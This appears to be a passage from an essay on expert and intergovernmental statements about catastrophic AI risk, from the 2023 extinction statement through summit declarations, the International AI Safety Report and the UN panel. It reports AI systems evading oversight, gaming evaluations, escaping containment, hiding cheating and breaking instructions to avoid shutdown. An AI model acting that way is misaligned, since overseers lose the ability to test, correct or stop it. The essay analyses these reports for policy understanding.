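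The letter tried to address each lab's fear of holding back alone. The institute believed that the labs would like a pause but felt pressure to keep up with one another, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. More than 1,100 people had signed when Fortune (2023) covered the launch, including Musk, Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, and Leahy. DeepMind researchers also signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not, so the labs never made the joint commitment that was supposed to reassure them. Altman objected that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". As Meyer remarked, the 22-word sentence that Altman later signed was hardly more nuanced, but it did not mention a pause.

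The institute also had trouble with its list of signatories. The letter leaked on social media before the launch, people added false names, and some real signatories hedged their support. The Center avoided false names by checking each signature. A list with false names is a poor basis for common knowledge, since readers can't tell who on it really agrees.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, is a cleaner comparison because it is almost as short as the extinction statement. In its preamble, the organisers reused the Center's formula, aiming to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures "oppose a rush to superintelligence". The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that the work would be safe and controllable.

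In some ways this demand did not narrow the range of signatories. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, reported signatories ranging from Bannon, an ally of Donald Trump, to a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hinton and Bengio signed again. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of October, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

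But the heads of those companies were not among the signatories the institute highlighted. The forum post *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* urged Musk, Hassabis and Amodei to sign. It argued that all three had said they wanted a slower pace or more time, and that signing would make it harder for them to dismiss coordination as impossible.

The company heads probably signed the 2023 statement for some reason other than its brevity. They signed that 22-word text, which contained no prohibition, but not a 30-word text that did. The comparison isn't perfect, because the race and its politics had changed a great deal in between. It fits Meyer's suspicion in 2023 that the lack of detail appealed to executives because it left their options open. They were still willing to make some requests. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei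 was among more than 1,200 AI company employees asking the US government to help build tools for a possible slowdown.

Some people defend vague statements, arguing that agreement on a goal has to come before agreement on a plan. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi, describes a dispute about this between the writers Dean Ball and Scott Alexander. Ball called the 2025 statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that enforcing a worldwide prohibition might require a global body with almost unchecked power, and that a concrete plan of that kind would not be pleasant to sign. Alexander replied that a general statement lets people discover that others care, and that they can then work out specific plans.

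Alexander's reply is a good defence of starting with a short text, but adding a demand doesn't guarantee that the signatories agree on it. The 2025 signatories called for a "prohibition", but one of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Russell saw it as a requirement for adequate safety measures.

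### Marketing and regulation

Many critics thought the extinction statement served the companies whose leaders had signed it. An AI that might end humanity must be very powerful, and a company that sells AI benefits if customers and investors believe AI is that powerful. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) cited the newspaper's columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" suited Altman's marketing strategy. The headline of Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* suggested that the warning was more hype.

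The writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected a bid for favourable rules. He called the Center's funding opaque and wondered whether the campaign was linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies had similarly asked for regulation and then been consulted when legislators wrote it. Altman's conduct that spring partly supported this suspicion. He favoured government licences for makers of large models, which an established company could obtain more easily than a newcomer. But when the European Union proposed binding rules, he threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe, then partly withdrew the threat. Lazar and colleagues argued more broadly that the greatest dangers of a technology usually come from the people who control it, and that the industry leaders who signed the statement had proposed rules that would entrench their own power.

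Hendrycks answered that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". The commercial explanation also doesn't fit many of the signatories. Hinton had just left Google to speak freely. McKibben had spent decades on climate change, a cause that competes with AI for attention, and told Meyer he signed because he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier. The statement contains no call for regulation. Leahy, who opposed the big labs' race, thought governments should simply believe the industry's warnings and regulate it.

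None of this clears the company heads. Lazar and his co-authors argued that if these leaders really believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. One answer is that most signatories expected the danger to come later, as the three critics themselves assumed. The Future of Life Institute had given another answer in March, which was that a worried lab may carry on because it expects its rivals to.

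That second answer is plausible, and it fits an assurance game in which the labs don't trust one another. But it means that a sincere leader and a cynical one would both sign the statement and keep building, so a rival can't tell them apart by their signatures. If competitors think the marketing charge might be true, the statement is a weaker signal between them, even if the charge is false.

### Present harms

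Other critics accepted that the signatories were sincere but thought they were drawing attention to the wrong problem. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about the "real harms" companies were doing in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted a critic who accused the industry of pointing at a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use, bias and pollution of the information ecosystem.

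Lazar and colleagues argued that if runaway AI is still some scientific advance away, harms that are already happening should come first, and people can reduce those without waiting to find out how future systems will work. They also doubted that a society that neglected current problems would manage future ones. They argued that long before an AI could destroy humanity on its own, a person with an AI's help could do the same kinds of damage. Although Schneier had signed the statement, he agreed with them that the more urgent risks deserved more weight.

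Hendrycks had anticipated the complaint. In the press release, the Center called it crucial to address the harm AI was already doing, and he said governments should tackle immediate risks such as malicious use and misinformation while also confronting the possibility of extinction. The pause letter's organisers similarly replied that the two concerns were "not mutually exclusive".

They are right that one person can worry about both extinction and present harms. But a call to make something a *priority* asks for attention and money, which are limited, so the critics' worry is reasonable even if nobody intends a distraction. Experiments could test whether talk of extinction reduces concern for present harms. Mentioning those harms would probably not have satisfied the critics. The pause letter had asked about propaganda and lost jobs, and AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi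 AI dangers ignores the real risks* still objected that misinformation and job losses were real risks, but not in the way the letter implied.

### Whether the statement proves a consensus

The Center published the names of the people who signed, but not how many it had asked or how many had refused, so readers can't tell from the 350 names what share of AI researchers agreed. Some experts also disagreed publicly. About a week after the launch, Andrew Ng, another leading AI researcher, published *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, in which he wrote that he respected some of the scientists who had signed. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Lajoie and Sridhar objected to the focus on a rogue superintelligence, even though both belonged to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Anyone following the debate closely could see that many experts were worried and that others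 of similar standing were not.

In the preamble, the organisers claimed only that a "growing number" of experts took the risks seriously, which was not an overstatement. They were less careful in 2025, when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* described the statement's purpose as establishing "a consensus about risks from AI". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, exaggerated more clearly that October when he said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. In the institute's poll, 5% of US adults supported the status quo of unregulated development, and 64% agreed that nobody should build superintelligence until it was provably safe and controllable. The 95% who did not support the status quo could include people who had no opinion or who rejected it without opposing a race.

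Later writers have used the 2023 statement in the same way. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a treaty led by the United States and China to halt dangerous AI development. They wrote that there was "a broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests) poses a significant threat of catastrophe, then cited the "hundreds of luminaries" who had signed the statement. But the signatories did not mention misalignment, and some may have been thinking mainly of human misuse.

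The survey that Scher and colleagues cited alongside the statement is better evidence, because it shows what share of those asked were concerned. In 2023, 38% of respondents who had published at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. That shows widespread concern, though most respondents put the chance below 10%.

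Politicians have generally cited the statement only to show that prominent people have warned about AI. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament as a warning from leading AI developers, academics and experts. The statement supports that use, but it is weaker evidence of what the signatories think now. Zvi, who signed it, suggested in 2025 that somebody ask them to reaffirm it, because he thought many people's views on AI risk had become much worse since.

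## The Bletchley Declaration and the summit texts that followed

No government signed the extinction statement, but five months later 28 governments and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which contained the word "catastrophic". Governments' beliefs about the danger matter in a race between companies because a government can fund, regulate or stop the work of companies on its territory.

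Rishi Sunak's UK government convened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its announcement, reproduced in ADS's *Countries agree to safe AI development in Bletchley Declaration* (2023), described the Bletchley Declaration as "establishing a shared understanding" of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. The Center for AI Safety had wanted a similar shared understanding among experts. The UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that the countries agreed to the declaration on the first day, so their officials had probably settled most of the wording beforehand.

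The United States and China both agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, as did countries as different as India, Brazil, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Ukraine. Russia is not among them. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

The summit's organisers invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. On the second day, ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, backed a separate statement, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Neither China nor any Chinese company was among them.

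### What the governments wrote

The declaration is about a thousand words long, and much of it concerns AI's benefits, human rights and development. These are the passages on extreme risk and what to do about it.

| Passage | Kind |
|---|---|
| Frontier AI has the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or not | Statement of fact |
| Substantial risks may come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Statement of fact |
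| People do not fully understand these models' capabilities, which makes the risks hard to predict | Statement of fact |
| Frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems | Statement of fact in form, but about a duty |
| Developers should be open about their plans to measure and limit harmful capabilities | Aim |
| Governments will focus on a shared scientific understanding of the risks and on risk-based national policies | Aim |
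| Governments "resolve" to cooperate more closely to identify and understand frontier risks, "and as appropriate act" | Promise |
| Governments "resolve" to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety | Promise |
| Governments "resolve" to keep up a global dialogue | Promise |

The statements of fact are cautious and give no probabilities or dates. The governments also avoided the term "loss of control", the usual name for the danger that most worries many AI safety researchers. It means that an AI system acts against people's intentions and they can no longer correct or stop it. A reader who knows the idea will recognise it in "issues of control", but a minister new to it could take the phrase to mean faulty software.

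The passage on responsibility concerns companies, none of which was a party to the declaration. The governments mentioned safety testing and evaluations as ways for developers to meet their responsibility, and "encouraged" openness. CSIS wrote that the declaration called on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing, but the governments did not ask companies to submit anything. They also set no penalty for companies that did nothing.

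In the declaration, the governments promise cooperation, research and more meetings. "As appropriate" or "where appropriate" occurs five times in the text, including once in the most important promise, and each government decides for itself what is appropriate. A government could keep every promise without limiting how fast its companies train larger models.

The declaration therefore made it common knowledge that 28 governments and the EU were willing to call catastrophic harm from frontier AI possible. Among those governments, this was common knowledge in nearly the full sense, because each had agreed to the same words at the same meeting and knew that the others had too. The companies that came to Bletchley Park almost certainly knew it as well. The wider public may have heard about a summit on AI safety, but probably few could have said what the governments had agreed.

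Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, welcomed a consensus that included Kenya, the United States and China. But he thought the test would be whether the governments cooperated on concrete steps, and he hoped the next summit would agree on international standards and monitoring. The declaration does not describe what any government would do if a model proved dangerous or a rival sped up its AI development. A Chinese official could learn from it that the US government thought a catastrophe was possible, but not whether the US would ever slow its own AI development to avoid one.

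### What a state's signature shows

A scientist who signs a public statement vouches only for her own opinion, but a state's signature usually means that many officials have checked the words. A foreign ministry is therefore unlikely to overlook how strong a word "catastrophic" is, as Schneier did with "extinction". Before the Paris summit of 2025, the EU's member states voted in writing on whether to endorse the summit's statement, even though it was not legally binding. The Council of the EU's notice of the result, *End of written procedure* (2025), shows that officials opened the vote on 5 February, extended it twice and closed it the following evening, after every delegation had voted in favour.

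However, a state's signature is worse evidence of belief. A government may sign because the text requires nothing of it, because it wants to please the host, or because staying out would look odd. Its view can also change after an election. The Biden administration agreed to the Bletchley Declaration and left office in January 2025. The British government's website now labels the chair's summary as the work of the "Sunak Conservative government", which lost power in 2024.

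Diplomatic wording also hides disagreement. When every party has to accept a text, it contains only words that the most reluctant party would tolerate, and readers cannot tell who wanted stronger ones. This makes the single use of "catastrophic" in the Bletchley Declaration more impressive, since neither the United States nor China insisted on removing it. It also means that if a later text omits the word, only a few governments may have wanted it left out.

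Governments often receive a summit declaration almost finished and decide whether to endorse it. Nine days before the New Delhi declaration of 2026, EU officials circulated a draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), that was nearly identical to the final version. The draft had the letters A, B and C in place of the endorsing countries' names.

### Seoul

At Seoul in May 2024, governments used a milder word for the danger but described loss of control much more precisely. On the first day, leaders of the ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley agreed to a short declaration, reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In the version published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, frontier developers have a "particular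 responsibility", rather than the "particularly strong" one described at Bletchley, and the leaders took note of safety commitments that 16 companies had just made.

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They wrote of "severe" rather than catastrophic risks. For example, they said a model might help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

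The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and stated an "ambition" to develop proposals "for consideration" before the next summit, in Paris. Of all the government texts from the four summits, theirs comes closest to setting a condition for restraint, because a rule for stopping has to specify when it applies. But they did not say what a company or a government would have to do when a model reached a threshold. The Independent made the plan sound firmer than it was, reporting that the countries would develop an internationally recognised threshold.

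China signed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' agreement at Seoul. It was not invited to the leaders' session, so we can infer little from its absence from their declaration. But it did attend the ministers' sessions. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists it as a participant in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) confirmed that it was there but not part of the agreement. It may have objected to the wording, to its exclusion the day before, or to something else. Brazil and Ireland, which had both agreed to the Bletchley text, were also missing from the ministers' list of signatories, while Mexico was added.

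### Paris and the two refusals

The statement from the AI Action Summit (2025), held in Paris in February 2025, no longer mentioned catastrophe, loss of control or the thresholds for severe risk. The signatories wrote instead about access to AI, jobs, energy use and the digital divide. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", but the only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people read and see.

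The published list of Paris signatories has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Other counts vary, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave a total of 64, so a few signatories may have joined later. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had also agreed to the Bletchley Declaration and were missing from the Paris list, but news coverage was mostly about the United States and the United Kingdom.

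Britain said it agreed with much of the statement but objected that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security" (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Five months later, the minister Twycross (2025) gave the House of Lords the same reasons in almost the same words. According to the news site PYMNTS, a British source told reporters that the UK had been unable to amend specific language in the text.

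Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the BBC it was difficult to see what exactly the government disagreed with. A British AI trade group welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. The prime minister's office denied that it was following the United States.

The United States declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reported that the country disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. Vice President JD Vance was clearer about the general direction of US policy, telling the summit that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but to talk about AI opportunity (the Spectator, *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). Nextgov's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (2025)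 quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who took this to mean that the US government "wanted no part" of the earlier summits' gloomier efforts.

The Paris statement did not contain the idea that AI could be catastrophic, so neither government rejected that idea by refusing to sign. Britain even complained that the text was too weak on security. Without the explanations, a reader could not have told from the missing signatures which government wanted the statement to include more about the dangers and which wanted less. Other governments learned far more about the American position from Vance's speech than from the missing signature.

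### New Delhi

A year later both countries signed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, as did China and Russia. The declaration had 88 endorsements by 21 February 2026 and 91 three days later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the published list.

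The New Delhi text committed its signatories to very little. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety", "risk" or "harm". At Bletchley the governments had called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the potential risks, but in New Delhi they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They also no longer assigned a special responsibility to frontier developers, and instead recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

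| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is catastrophe named? | Yes | Not by that word; "severe risks", including chemical and biological weapons | No | No |
| Is loss of control named? | Yes, vaguely: "issues of control" | Yes, in detail: models that evade human oversight | No | No |
| What did governments promise? | Cooperation, a research network, continued dialogue | Work on thresholds for severe risk, with proposals hoped for before Paris | Work on information integrity and transparency; a global dialogue and a scientific panel through the UN | Further cooperation; they took note of voluntary initiatives |
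| Who signed? | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and China; New Zealand later | 27 countries and the EU, including the US and UK | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, UK, China and Russia |
| Who stayed out? | Russia not on the list | China attended but did not sign | The US and UK refused | No leading AI power |

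The United States could endorse this text without changing its policy. Speaking for the White House in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggested that Washington might support cooperation if it was voluntary and non-binding. Endorsing the text didn't require much interest from China either, which TIME described as "all but absent" from the summit. The 91 endorsements of this text therefore show less about the danger than the 29 at Bletchley did.

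### Whether later silence undid anything

Some people see nothing worrying in this. It is still public knowledge that 28 governments called catastrophic harm possible in 2023, and the UK government still listed all of them when it updated its page two days after the Paris summit ended. A meeting about jobs and energy doesn't have to repeat every earlier warning. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) said India had "widened the lens" to development, and there is a fair case for doing so, because many of the countries that came to New Delhi have little say over frontier AI but a lot to gain or lose from its spread. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Expert Comment*, welcomed the shift in Paris away from AI safety. Governments could also leave the extreme risks to more specialised work, such as that of the new AI safety institutes and the expert report commissioned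 at Bletchley.

The timing partly supports this view. Before the American government changed, South Korea had added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda in May 2024, and French officials had told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics in Paris. The American position also can't fully explain the Paris text, which left out catastrophe even though the United States didn't sign it.

But in an assurance game, each side acts on what it expects the other to do now, and a statement from 2023 is weak evidence of that if its signatory has since said something different. Vance and Kratsios spoke in public, to many of the same governments. Kratsios criticised a focus on "speculative risks" and wanted to replace fear with hope. A government that heard them could still be sure of what the United States had agreed to at Bletchley, but it had much less reason to think that the current administration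 agreed. In the two-lab example, even a modest loss of confidence in its rival can tip a lab from holding back to racing.

The speeches are stronger evidence of a change than the omissions in the texts, because a declaration with 91 parties may leave out a subject for many reasons. The missing thresholds are harder to excuse as a change of topic, because the ministers at Seoul had named the Paris summit as the date for proposals. A government that had been counting on those proposals could see that the Paris statement did not mention them, and would have had good reason to expect less from the next such announcement. The later summits therefore left the record of Bletchley intact but made it an even weaker guide to what governments would do.

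Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, on the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists its priorities as seizing AI's opportunities and encouraging "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is the government's delegate for the summit. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, wants the summit to concentrate on international law and commonly accepted global rules. Those rules would be hard to reconcile with the position Kratsios set out in New Delhi. The published priorities do not mention catastrophe or loss of control, though the organisers say they have left the framework open to new developments.

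## The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations panel

While governments were dropping mentions of catastrophe from their summit texts, experts they had commissioned at Bletchley Park kept writing about it. Yoshua Bengio has chaired the International AI Safety Report from the start, and each edition has come out before a summit: an interim one before Seoul, the first full one before Paris and the second before New Delhi. A one-sentence statement can show that people are worried, but a long assessment also gives readers the evidence, which might help them agree on how large the danger is.

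### Who writes the report and who only comments

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition under Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Bengio and colleagues describe two rounds of review. Specialists read early drafts, then a consolidated draft went to companies, civil society groups, senior advisers and an Expert Advisory Panel. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of that panel. The writers used the panel's technical feedback where they saw fit.

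Governments therefore have a say in the report but cannot veto it. Some nominees have closer ties to their governments than others. On the first edition's panel, listed in *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), France's nominee came from its national AI coordination office and Britain's was a chief scientific adviser from the ministry in charge, while China's nominee, Yi Zeng, came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Chile's came from a university.

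The disclaimer about governments' views also covers the individual writers and advisers, and even Bengio, who has final responsibility for the text. Read literally, it means that nobody vouches for every finding, which is ordinary for a review of other people's research. Bengio's staff at the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report suggested stronger support in a press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), which called the report "backed by" the panel.

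Two governments gave their own views in the forewords. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, praised the report's "robust, evidence-based analysis" and wrote mostly about trust, adoption and prosperity. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister whose government was about to host the New Delhi summit, called the world's frameworks for managing AI risk "still immature". He also drew attention to "if-then" commitments, which are promises to take a given precaution if a model reaches a given level of capability. Neither minister mentioned catastrophe or loss of control.

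Governments are much more involved in producing the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Scientists write the reports and draft a summary for policymakers. Government delegates then review the summary with them line by line, and a sentence stays only if the delegates accept it. Each government has therefore agreed to every sentence of the summary and knows that the others have too. This is close to an ideal public basis for common knowledge among governments, and it means that a government that later disputes the summary is contradicting text it accepted.

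No government is in that position with the AI report. A minister whose country nominated an adviser can dismiss any finding without breaking a commitment. But the looser procedure has advantages, because line-by-line approval is slow and lets the most reluctant government influence the wording. Bengio's team delivered the interim edition about six months after Bletchley and could write plainly about "loss of control", a term the governments at Bletchley had avoided.

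### What each edition said about loss of control

In the foreword to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), Bengio wrote that experts agreed on some things and disagreed about others, especially the capabilities and risks of future systems. The *Interim Report* described broad agreement that existing AI could not cause a loss of control, but disagreement about future AI. Some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it improbable but severe enough to deserve attention. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), described much the same spread of opinion.

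By the autumn of 2025, AI was changing too fast for an annual report to stay current. Bengio's team published a short "key update" in October on new capabilities and their implications for risk, and another in November on safeguards and risk management.

In the second full edition, in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also wrote that models now more commonly told tests from real use and found loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The edition's main findings on extreme risks fall fairly neatly into those they treated as established and those they left open.

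| Subject | Treated as established | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Capabilities kept improving through 2025, especially in mathematics, coding and autonomous work | Whether progress to 2030 will slow, continue or accelerate dramatically |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations | Whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
| Biological weapons | Models can give expert-level laboratory instructions | How far practical obstacles, such as getting materials, still stop people |
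| Loss of control | Current systems can't cause it | How likely it is with future systems |

The International AI Safety Report describes a high degree of convergence among its authors on the core findings. They agree most on matters that have been measured and least on how likely a catastrophe is. The executive summary gives no probability of catastrophe, so it offers a lab head no number for judging whether the danger is high enough for mutual restraint to make sense.

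The International AI Safety Report 2026 also had a narrower scope. The 2025 edition had covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the new one dealt only with "emerging risks", those arising at the frontier of AI capabilities. The report explained that uncertainty about these risks was high and that other bodies, including a new UN panel, could cover the rest. The summits, by contrast, were moving towards jobs, access and development.

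The February edition used evidence from before December 2025, and its reassurance about current systems was soon out of date. On 23 September 2026, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* described AI agents from leading companies that had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. Those incidents count as loss of control only if nobody could see a way to stop the agents. But a reader who relied on the February edition would have been less prepared for them than someone who had heard the speech.

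### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. If policymakers act early, they may adopt useless or harmful measures that are hard to undo, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report concentrates on emerging risks because Bengio and colleagues thought the dilemma was most severe where scientific understanding was weakest.

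The dilemma is a problem for anyone who hopes that common knowledge will lead to restraint. Suppose that rival companies or governments will hold back only once they all know that the others accept the danger. If they accept it only when the evidence is conclusive, and the evidence becomes conclusive only after a disaster or a near miss, they won't hold back until after that event. Better testing would help, but the International AI Safety Report found that reliable testing had become harder because models were increasingly able to recognise tests.

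The International AI Safety Report offers no solution to the dilemma. To make it less severe, the report sets out what researchers know as concretely as possible and lists, in each section, the gaps that new research could fill.

### The American withdrawal

The first edition listed the US Department of Commerce as a contributor, but the second does not list the United States among the countries that nominated panel members. Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the US government had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The government gave no public reason, and the Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment. The government may have disliked something in the report, or it may have been withdrawing from international bodies in general, since it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before.

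Other governments can infer little from the withdrawal about what American officials think of the danger, because a nominee would not have committed Washington to the findings anyway. They can infer more about American willingness to cooperate. A Chinese official could see that the United States would not put its name to even a document that required nothing of it, while China still did. The report did not depend on American support, but Bengio said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

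American companies stayed involved in the report. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed its 2026 edition, although Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement.

The United States objected more openly to a rival body at the United Nations, though its objection was about who should assess AI rather than whether AI is dangerous. The General Assembly decided in 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI, and in February 2026 it appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*, the United States argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate, and Ukraine was worried about the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions.

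### The United Nations panel

The panel's task is to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI every year without prescribing policy. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the UN chose the members from more than 2,600 candidates. The members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. They include two Americans, two Chinese and one Russian. They elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

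The members first met in March 2026 and finished their first assessment in about three months. It came out on 1 July as the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel described the text as a "broad consensus" of its members, none of whom had to endorse every point.

| | IPCC summary for policymakers | International AI Safety Report | UN panel's preliminary report |
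|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the words? | Scientists and governments, line by line | A writing team under the chair | The 40 panel members |
| What do governments do? | Approve every sentence | Nominate advisers who comment | Appoint the members through the General Assembly |
| Do governments assert the findings? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it prescribe policy? | No | No | No |

The UN panel used stronger language about catastrophe than Bengio's other team had in February's International AI Safety Report. The panel wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that evidence is accumulating of AI agents violating instructions. In laboratory tests, AI systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.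 The panel's executive summary doesn't repeat the February finding that current systems lack the capabilities to cause loss of control.

That passage uses "catastrophic" broadly. The panel's examples of what novices might do with AI include biotechnology, fraud and financial manipulation, and most fraud is not catastrophic. The panel also listed the malicious use of biology among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, because the extent of the danger and the conditions for an intentionally created pandemic remain poorly understood.

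The panel came close to addressing restraint in two places. They wrote that shared international standards could help avoid a "race to the bottom" between companies and countries. They also wanted rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting to ensure that people "do not build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". They did not specify who should stop building, or when. The General Assembly had also barred them from considering military AI, so they could not assess one of governments' main reasons for racing.

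The panel's version of the evidence dilemma puts more weight on acting early. The panel warned that the evidence may come too late to act on, and its executive summary doesn't mention the risk that hasty measures will do harm. It added that evidence is scarce partly because developers hold most of it, and government experts mainly receive the test data that companies choose to share.

The launch was as explicit an attempt to create common knowledge as the extinction statement had been. "We can no longer say we did not know," said António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, as UN News (2026) reported. He told governments not to wait. Bengio was more careful in the panel's press release, saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Someone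 who thinks catastrophe very unlikely could agree with Bengio, so less is known about the danger than Guterres's remark suggests.

The panel presented its findings to governments at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to Mila, the co-chairs wanted delegates to treat the findings as a common baseline. Catastrophic risk does not seem to have dominated the meeting. *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (Zhang, 2026) led with the call for inclusive and collaborative governance, Guterres's appeal for the billions of people without access to AI, and the safety of children.

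The report also drew criticism from people who wanted more attention to the companies. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the humans who develop and train it. He feared that policymakers using the report would copy the omission. His criticism of the definition is fair, but elsewhere in the report, as he acknowledged, the panel did blame design and deployment decisions for harm.

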